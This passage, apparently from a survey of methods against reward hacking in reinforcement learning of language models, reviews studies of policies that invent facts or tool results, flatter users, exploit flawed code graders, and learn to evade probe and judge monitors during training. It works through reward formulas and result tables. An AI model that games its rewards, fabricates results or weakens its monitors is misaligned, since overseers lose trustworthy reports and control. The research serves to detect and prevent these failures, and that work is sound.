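Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, looked for false statements anywhere in a response, using documents that the policy had not chosen. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on real user requests, using GRPO. For each request they collected up to ten web pages in advance. During training, a search program picks the passages closest to the response, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, looks for contradictions. The reward is

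$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the larger model finds no contradiction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policies had no search tool, so the experiment measures false statements in general rather than invented tool results. The table gives results for the 8B model. The first two columns are error rates, the third is the average score on ten tests of other skills, and the last is the score on one of those ten, which tests how well the model answers open-ended requests.

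| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Other skills | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| Judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| Share of claims with support | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| No contradictions (1 or 0) | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 | 53.9 |

The 4B model improved similarly, from 66.2 to 37.7 per cent on long answers and from 68.7 to 41.9 per cent on short ones, while its average on the other skills fell from 58.7 to 58.2.

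Long answers became less accurate when the judge rated quality without checking facts, as the second row shows. In an example from Chen and colleagues, correcting a factual error raised such a judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

The team stopped training if the score on any of the ten skill tests fell by more than 10 per cent, which partly explains the method's good record on those tests. This rule can't be the whole explanation, though, because the run that rewarded the share of supported claims lost 23 per cent on AlpacaEval.

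The binary reward is harder to exploit than a graded reward equal to the share of supported claims. Under the graded reward, a response with ten claims, one of them invented, scores 0.9. Adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 0.95 without removing the invention. Under the binary reward, both versions score 0. Chen and colleagues found that the policy trained with the graded reward did add irrelevant facts or retreat into generalities.

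A policy can also exploit the binary reward by saying less. If each claim independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a response with ten claims avoids contradiction 35 per cent of the time and one with three claims 73 per cent of the time. The reward gives no credit for the seven extra claims. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with a coefficient $\beta$, counteracts this incentive. In an ablation with $\beta = 0.001$, the policy learned to write short, uninformative answers, and raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The main 8B run used 0.001 without the same problem, so the ablation probably concerns the 4B model, and the right setting seems to vary between models.

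In the successful 8B run, the policy made fewer claims, but most of those it dropped were wrong. Its biographies went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. CaRR penalizes omissions, which the binary reward does not, because its list of requirements is fixed before training. But unlike the binary reward, it doesn't penalize extra fabricated claims.

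The check also misses inventions that no document contradicts. Chen and colleagues found the web pages by searching with an existing response to the same request, so the pages cover what that response discussed. If the policy invents a detail about something else, the pages may not mention it, and the response passes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the stored pages can't contain everything, but expect them to expose most errors.

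### Rewards for admitting failure

Search-R1's exact-match reward gives a policy no incentive to admit that its search failed instead of inventing an answer. A wrong answer and an admission of failure both earn 0, so any guess with some chance of being right earns more on average than admitting failure.

Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. If the policy has a chance $p$ of being right, answering pays when

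$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The threshold is one half when $c = 1$ and three quarters when $c = 3$. The same calculation applies to extra answers. If each correct name adds 1 to the reward and each wrong name subtracts $c$, adding Barack Obama to the directors of *Inception* raises the expected reward only if the chance that he directed it exceeds $c/(1+c)$.

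A developer can get the same result by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. Adding $c$ to all three rewards and dividing by $1+c$ gives 1 for a right answer, $c/(1+c)$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so both versions produce identical advantages. For example, giving half a point for abstaining has the same effect on training as a penalty of 1 for errors.

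Chen and colleagues' binary reward is an extreme case, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns the full point. The threshold is then 1, and a policy that cared only about reward would never need to answer. The penalty for drifting keeps it answering. The best policy under reward $r$ and this penalty has

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $x$ the question and $y$ the response. A right answer and an abstention have the same reward, so they keep the odds they had against each other in the starting model, while wrong answers lose ground to both.

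When allowed to abstain, the 8B model did so on 55.2 per cent of PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts. Wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 per cent of all questions. The published figures imply that right answers also fell, but only from about 20 to 18 per cent. When told to give its best guess, the model was right 20.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20.2 before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

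*Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards the same honesty when a tool fails. The policy works in a simulated environment that returns prepared tool outputs, and a judge accepts a response if it shows the intended behaviour, for example by acknowledging the failure instead of making up a result. Because the developers prepare the failure, the judge only has to recognise an admission. The KG-R1 policy faces a similar situation after an error message. However, a policy might learn to be honest only about the prepared failures.

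#### Matching the reward to the question

In *To Answer or to Abstain* (July 2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues studied abstention in search agents. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that require combining several facts from Wikipedia. They started some runs directly from that model and others after supervised training on 5,000 example searches.

A fixed reward for abstaining failed in the direct runs. With a reward of only 0.05, the policy came to abstain on 99.9 per cent of questions and got none right, whereas a run without the reward reached 49.3 per cent correct. This probably happened because early attempts rarely succeeded, so the small, certain reward for abstaining was higher than the average reward for searching. Once every attempt in a group abstains, all the rewards are equal and GRPO gives no signal for changing the policy.

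Their method, AWA-RL, sets the reward separately for each question. An agent trained without abstention first attempts every training question, which gives an estimate $p$ of the chance of success. Abstaining then has a base reward of

$$1 - \max(p,\, 0.05)^{\gamma},$$

where the "courage" factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $p$ is also the current policy's chance of being right, answering pays above 50 per cent when $\gamma = 1$, and above about 25 per cent when $\gamma = 0.2$. A second term lowers the reward if the policy abstains more often than expected across a batch, and raises it if it abstains less often.

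The table gives results after supervised training, as percentages of all questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 19.3 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |

AWA-RL removed more than a third of the wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by 2.3 points. When the agent did answer, it was right 66.2 per cent of the time, up from 55.9. A fixed reward of 0.2 led to almost the same number of wrong answers but lowered the share of right ones by 6.4 points, so matching the reward to the question seems worthwhile.

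The correction for excessive abstention can work against honesty, however. Suppose the method expects the policy to abstain on 20 per cent of a batch, but it abstains on 60 per cent. The formula then reduces the reward for abstaining on a question from a base of 0.3 to −0.35, which is less than the 0 for a wrong answer. In that batch, a policy that found nothing would earn more by making up an answer. The correction prevents the policy from collapsing into constant abstention, but it also rewards, at least temporarily, the fabrication that the method is meant to remove.

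The study counts wrong answers, not invented search results, so a policy that invented a result and then answered correctly would count as a success. Zhang, Fan and colleagues also point out that models tend to know less about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages. An agent trained this way may abstain more often on questions about them.

### Unreliable sources and mistaken judges

All these rewards are affected by errors in their sources. If a web page is wrong and the policy is right, a contradiction check gives the policy a reward of 0 and trains it to repeat the page. Menick and colleagues used whatever Google returned without trying to filter it. They doubted that a list of trusted sites would solve the problem, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim. Comparing several pages helps only if they didn't copy the mistake from one another.

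Checking claims for support and truth again relies on a learned evaluator, which can misread a passage. Zhang, Lv and colleagues reviewed their evaluator's verdicts on ten attempts by hand and found that it was right on 97.7 per cent of 128 entities and 95.1 per cent of 164 requirements. With about ten requirements per question, that is about one wrong verdict for every two questions. All ten attempts came from the agent before reinforcement learning, so the review couldn't establish whether the evaluator stayed accurate once a policy was training against it.

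The judge's instructions also matter. When Chen and colleagues had the same Qwen3-32B judge rate factuality from 0 to 10 instead of searching for contradictions, the policy learned to exploit the judge's bias toward certain styles of response.

One safeguard is to grade the trained policy with a different judge from the one used in training. THUDM's *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), the code repository for CaRR, uses a DeepSeek model for the training reward and GPT-5 to grade the final answers. Chen and colleagues trained against Qwen3-32B but graded long answers with GPT-4.1 models. Their best evidence comes from GPQA, a multiple-choice science test that a program can mark, where wrong answers fell from 50.0 to 28.3 per cent. A policy that had only learned to fool Qwen3-32B would not have improved there, though multiple-choice questions can't show how often the trained policy misled the judge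 in longer answers.

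## Hardening the evaluator and restraining the policy

A developer who has no source to check claims against, or lacks the resources to check them all, can still use defences that give the reward no new information. These defences limit how far training can move the policy or make the evaluator harder to exploit. Researchers have tested most of them on verbosity, flattery or coding exploits, and only one of the experiments below trained a policy that was inventing facts.

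### The KL penalty

The most common restraint charges the policy for moving away from its starting model. The charge is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Training then maximises the average of

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\beta$ the price of moving. A response costs more the more likely training has made it.

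This makes the penalty weakest against habits the starting model already has. Suppose the starting model invents a tool result in a share $p$ of its attempts, and training produces a policy that always does so but otherwise writes as before. Each such attempt becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the average penalty is $\beta \ln(1/p)$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.15 points if $p$ is 5 per cent and 0.69 points if $p$ is one in a million. If KG-R1's retrieval bonus came from scanning the transcript, an invented block earned a full point, so fabrication would still increase the net reward in either case.

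Wen et al. and Naboulsi both found fabrication in models before reinforcement learning. A penalty for diverging from such a starting model does not discourage the policy from keeping that fabrication.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested the penalty on a coding exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 updates on programming problems whose grader had a flaw, so that a wrong program could earn as much as a correct one. They then compared an ordinary KL penalty with one that applies only under the *default prompt*, meaning a prompt with no system instructions. The policy earns its reward under a "programmer" prompt $s$, and training adds a separate charge for changes in how it responds under the default prompt $s_0$:

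$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(s) + w\, \mathbb{E}\big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\big].$$

The table shows percentages on held-out problems, with $\beta$ and $w$ both set to 0.05. The last two columns are averages over three prompts that the team did not use when rewarding the policy, including one that forbade exploiting the grader.

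| Training | Correct, programmer prompt | Hacked, programmer prompt | Correct, other prompts | Hacked, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| No penalty | 45.4 | 49.8 | 43.5 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 | 0.0 | 40.2 | 0.0 |
| Penalty under default prompt | 44.2 | 0.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |

The ordinary penalty stopped the hacking but also prevented most of the learning. Under the programmer prompt it kept 2.7 of the 7.4 points that unrestrained training gained, while the penalty under the default prompt kept 6.2. The difference in hacking is far too large to be chance, but the difference in accuracy is less certain because each figure averages three training runs and the standard deviation between runs reached 6.3 points. The team reports the ordinary penalty at only one weight, and a lighter one might have kept more of the gain.

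The exploit added 3 points of reward, so it would still have raised the total after a penalty of 0.69. This comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but it suggests that the ordinary penalty worked by slowing the policy so much that it never found the exploit in 200 updates. The policy might have found it in a longer run.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect of their penalty to a default character that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. They argue that if training leaves this character unchanged, the policy rarely tries the exploit, so reinforcement learning has little to reinforce. When they instead taught the model the exploit directly, through supervised training on examples, a similar penalty did not remove it. The model still used the exploit in 74.2 per cent of cases under the training prompt, but in only 10.7 per cent under other prompts.

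Nobody has tested this penalty on fabricated tool results, and the coding task may overstate how well it would work on them. Every problem statement in that task mentioned the grading function, so the exploit was available under the default prompt too, and the penalty could discourage it there. A search agent usually learns the format of tool results from its instructions. Without them, it would have little reason to write a result block, so the penalty might barely affect fabrication. A developer could keep the tool instructions in the default prompt, but the method would then be closer to the ordinary penalty.

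### Filtering what the reward model uses

A reward model trained on human preferences can learn that longer answers tend to win, and then reward length for its own sake. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tried to remove such features with a reward model called InfoRM. It compresses each response into an internal representation $S$ and computes the reward from $S$ alone. Training maximises

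$$I(S; Y) - \beta\, I(X; S \mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the pair of responses, $Y$ records which one people preferred, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. In practice, the model adds random noise to $S$ and pays a charge for every detail that survives the noise. A feature stays in $S$ only if it helps predict preferences by more than it costs.

The team found that responses which GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking lay far from the starting model's responses in this representation. They measured the distance by

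$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)},$$

with $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ the mean and covariance of the starting model's responses. The formula counts a deviation as large if it goes in a direction in which ordinary responses vary little. Subtracting a multiple of $D$ from the reward gives a penalty that, unlike the KL penalty, leaves the policy free to change its wording as long as the representation stays in the usual region. The share of responses that are statistical outliers also serves as a warning sign during training. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking.

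Miao and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO and had GPT-4 compare their responses. On requests for help, the Llama2-7B policy trained on InfoRM won 58.5 per cent of comparisons against one trained on a standard reward model and lost 13.9 per cent. InfoRM did less well on prompts that test harmlessness. With Qwen2.5-7B, it won 29.7 per cent and lost 37.8 per cent against a policy trained on a standard reward model with a KL penalty. With the outlier penalty added, it won 33.9 per cent and lost 27.1 per cent.

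The hacking in these experiments consisted of excessive caution, off-target answers and repetitive or verbose text. The only measurement related to truth is the reward models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, where InfoRM scored higher with all four models, by 0.6 to 6.2 points. TruthfulQA tests whether a reward model scores true answers above common misconceptions, and no policy was trained against the benchmark.

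For fabricated sources, the filter could even do harm. In *Search Arena*, users gave almost equal credit to supporting and irrelevant citations, while the number of citations predicted their votes. If a reward model were trained on such votes, InfoRM's objective would favor keeping the count and discarding whatever indicates support, because support carries almost no information about $Y$. The outlier penalty has the same weakness as the KL penalty, since invented citations are not outliers if the starting model often writes them.

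### Training a detector against an adversary

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, look for exploits before the policy can learn them. Their method, ARA, first trains two models against a frozen reward model. A language model called the Hacker searches for responses that score well for bad reasons. A classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal representation and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

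$$R(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y),$$

minus a KL penalty. It falls when the Auditor recognises an exploit, so the Hacker has to keep finding new ones, and the Auditor keeps training on what it finds.

The Auditor needs labelled examples, but a high-scoring response from the Hacker may simply be good. The team therefore scores each one by

$$(1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ is how far the reward of the Hacker's response exceeds that of the response people preferred, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ measures how closely the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred one does, with 1 meaning the directions are identical. If the rejected response has a reward of 0.2, the preferred one 0.6 and the Hacker's 1.0, then $G = 1$. With $C = 0.2$ the score is 0.8, and the response is a likely exploit, but with $C = 0.9$ the score is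 only 0.1.

In the second stage, the team freezes the Auditor and trains a fresh policy with PPO on the reward $R \cdot A^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, a response that the Auditor rates at 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its reward, and one rated at 0.21 keeps 4 per cent. The rewards must be positive, because the multiplication would raise a negative reward by bringing it closer to zero.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Flattery is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming is how often it exploits visible tests instead of solving a programming problem.

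| Method | Flattery | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
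| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA reduced all the exploits more than the other methods did and lost almost no helpfulness. Part of this came from retraining the reward model on the Hacker's discoveries, and the rest presumably came from the Auditor. The InfoRM in this comparison is the earlier version, without the outlier penalty.

The most informative result for fabrication is that the reward model already contained information that could expose the exploits, but was not trained to use it in the score. The team collected 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses with high rewards. The reward model scored the two groups almost the same, with averages of 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploitative ones. The Auditor, which used the same network's internal representation, gave them 0.89 and 0.21.

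ARA has not been tested on invented sources, and its method of choosing examples would probably miss many of them. An invented citation that raises the reward for the same reasons as a real one has a $C$ near 1, so the formula discards it as a probable good response. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures of this kind may need a different remedy. Leaving $C$ out of the formula raised gaming only from 18.4 to 21.7 per cent, so a developer could omit it, but the Auditor would then also learn to flag excellent honest answers. An Auditor trained on other exploits gives limited protection. One trained on flattery reduced gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent, while one trained on gaming itself reduced it to 19.6 per cent.

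### Monitors during training

The Auditor stays fixed while the new policy trains, so the policy could in principle learn to get past it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied how often this happens with simpler detectors. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, ten runs for each set-up, while a monitor examined the outputs. The monitor was either a probe on the policy's internal states or a larger language model acting as a judge. They either penalized flagged outputs or dropped them from training. Every run also had a KL penalty of 0.001, but without a monitor, all the runs on the standard coding task still ended up hacking.

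The coding task was a version of the one Zhao and colleagues used. In most runs, the policy still hacked when it was penalised for whatever the monitor flagged, even though the monitors had been fairly accurate beforehand. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did as well or better with the same or lower accuracy.

Random mistakes by the monitor are less harmful because honesty can still earn more than hacking. A hack earned 3.5 points and a flag deducted 3, so if the monitor is right 90 per cent of the time, a hack earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35 per cent of the time and earns about 1.25 on average after false alarms. The two earn the same when the monitor is about 82 per cent accurate. A simulated monitor's accuracy stays fixed, but a real monitor's accuracy can fall as the policy changes, and if it falls below that level, hacking earns more again.

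In three closely examined runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43 per cent. Three other judges, which had played no part in training, lost between 30 and 34 per cent on the same outputs. Grading a policy with a different judge from the one used in training is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, at least for this task. More capable judges lost less accuracy, although all the judges had scored about the same before training.

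Using probes sometimes reduced hacking and sometimes only made it harder to detect. To check whether detection had become harder, the team ran the same text through the starting model and the trained policy and compared the probe's scores. A probe built from the outputs of three earlier hacking runs suppressed hacking in new runs, but its score for the same text was 0.32 lower in the trained policy than in the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's internal states had changed in a way that weakened the probe, even though hacking stayed suppressed. Dropping flagged outputs instead of penalising them prevented this change entirely, though some runs still hacked. With judges, dropping outputs had no advantage over penalising them.

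Stronger penalties reduced hacking but increased the pressure to evade the monitor. At the highest penalty, 40 per cent of the runs with a probe collapsed into producing only incorrect programs. Without any monitor, easier training problems reduced the share of runs that hacked from 100 to 60 per cent. The calculation for KG-R1 is consistent with this, since inventing results earns more reward than looking them up only when real lookups seldom succeed.

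#### Invented facts in biographies

One of the tasks concerned fabricated information. The policy wrote a one-paragraph biography of a famous person without access to any source. A language model extracted the factual claims, another checked them against the start of the person's Wikipedia article, and a judge rated the quality. The reward was

$$\frac{n_{\text{supported}}}{n} + 2\min\!\Big(\frac{n}{15},\,1\Big) + \text{quality},$$

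less a penalty for overly simple sentences, where $n$ is the number of claims. Ignoring quality, a biography with five claims, two of them supported, earns 1.07. Adding ten invented claims raises this to 2.13. The reward contained a source check and still favoured invention, much like the checklist reward in *Learning to Learn from Context*.

The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. A detail score of 1 means 15 or more claims. The improved monitors flagged more outputs, and the team combined them with easier biography subjects. The improved judge was also a more capable model, and the improved probe dropped flagged outputs instead of penalising them.

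| Training | Detail | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Simple judge | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Simple probe | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| No monitor, detail counted once | 0.37 | 0.49 |

Wong and colleagues counted a biography as hacked if its detail score was above 0.70 and less than 20 per cent of its claims had support. By that measure, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 percentage points, to almost nothing, while the improved probe reduced it by 9 points. The probe had detected 68 per cent of hallucinated biographies in a test before training, but it detected only about 30 per cent of those produced during training.

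The improved judge's success looks more modest when measured by the number of claims. Multiplying the averages gives about six claims per biography, about two of them supported, compared with four or five for the starting model, one of them supported. The judge kept the policy from inventing large amounts of detail, but the policy still made about four unsupported claims per biography, slightly more than before training. Some of these may be true, because the check used only the first 2,000 tokens of each article. Changing the reward so that detail counted once worked better than any monitor, with nearly half of all claims supported.

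The training program gave the Wikipedia text only to the model that verified claims, so the judge presumably relied on its own knowledge or on the style of the biography. Either could work for famous people, but a judge that knew nothing about the subject could rely only on style.

### When the evaluator's input lacks the fact

None of these methods can supply a fact that is missing from the evaluator's input, even if the developer retrains the evaluator with perfect labels. Suppose a developer uses the server's log to label 1,000 database replies, 700 real and 300 invented, and the invented ones match the server's format and content exactly. The best possible detector gives every reply a 70 per cent chance of being real. With $\gamma = 2$, ARA's gate would multiply every reply's reward by 0.49.

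This could make matters worse. If KG-R1's program computed its retrieval bonus from the transcript, the reward for a real lookup and for an invented one would both fall from 2 points to 0.98. A policy that skipped the database and answered correctly from memory would still get 1 point, provided the detector passed it, so training would slightly favour not searching. A KL penalty doesn't use the missing fact either, because it penalizes text that has become more likely, whether or not the text is true.

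The methods help more when the evaluator has the relevant fact but its score doesn't reflect it, as may have happened with the absurd list of directors for *Inception*. But training a detector for such cases requires examples labelled as real or invented, and the reliable source for those labels is the server's log, which the reward function could read directly.
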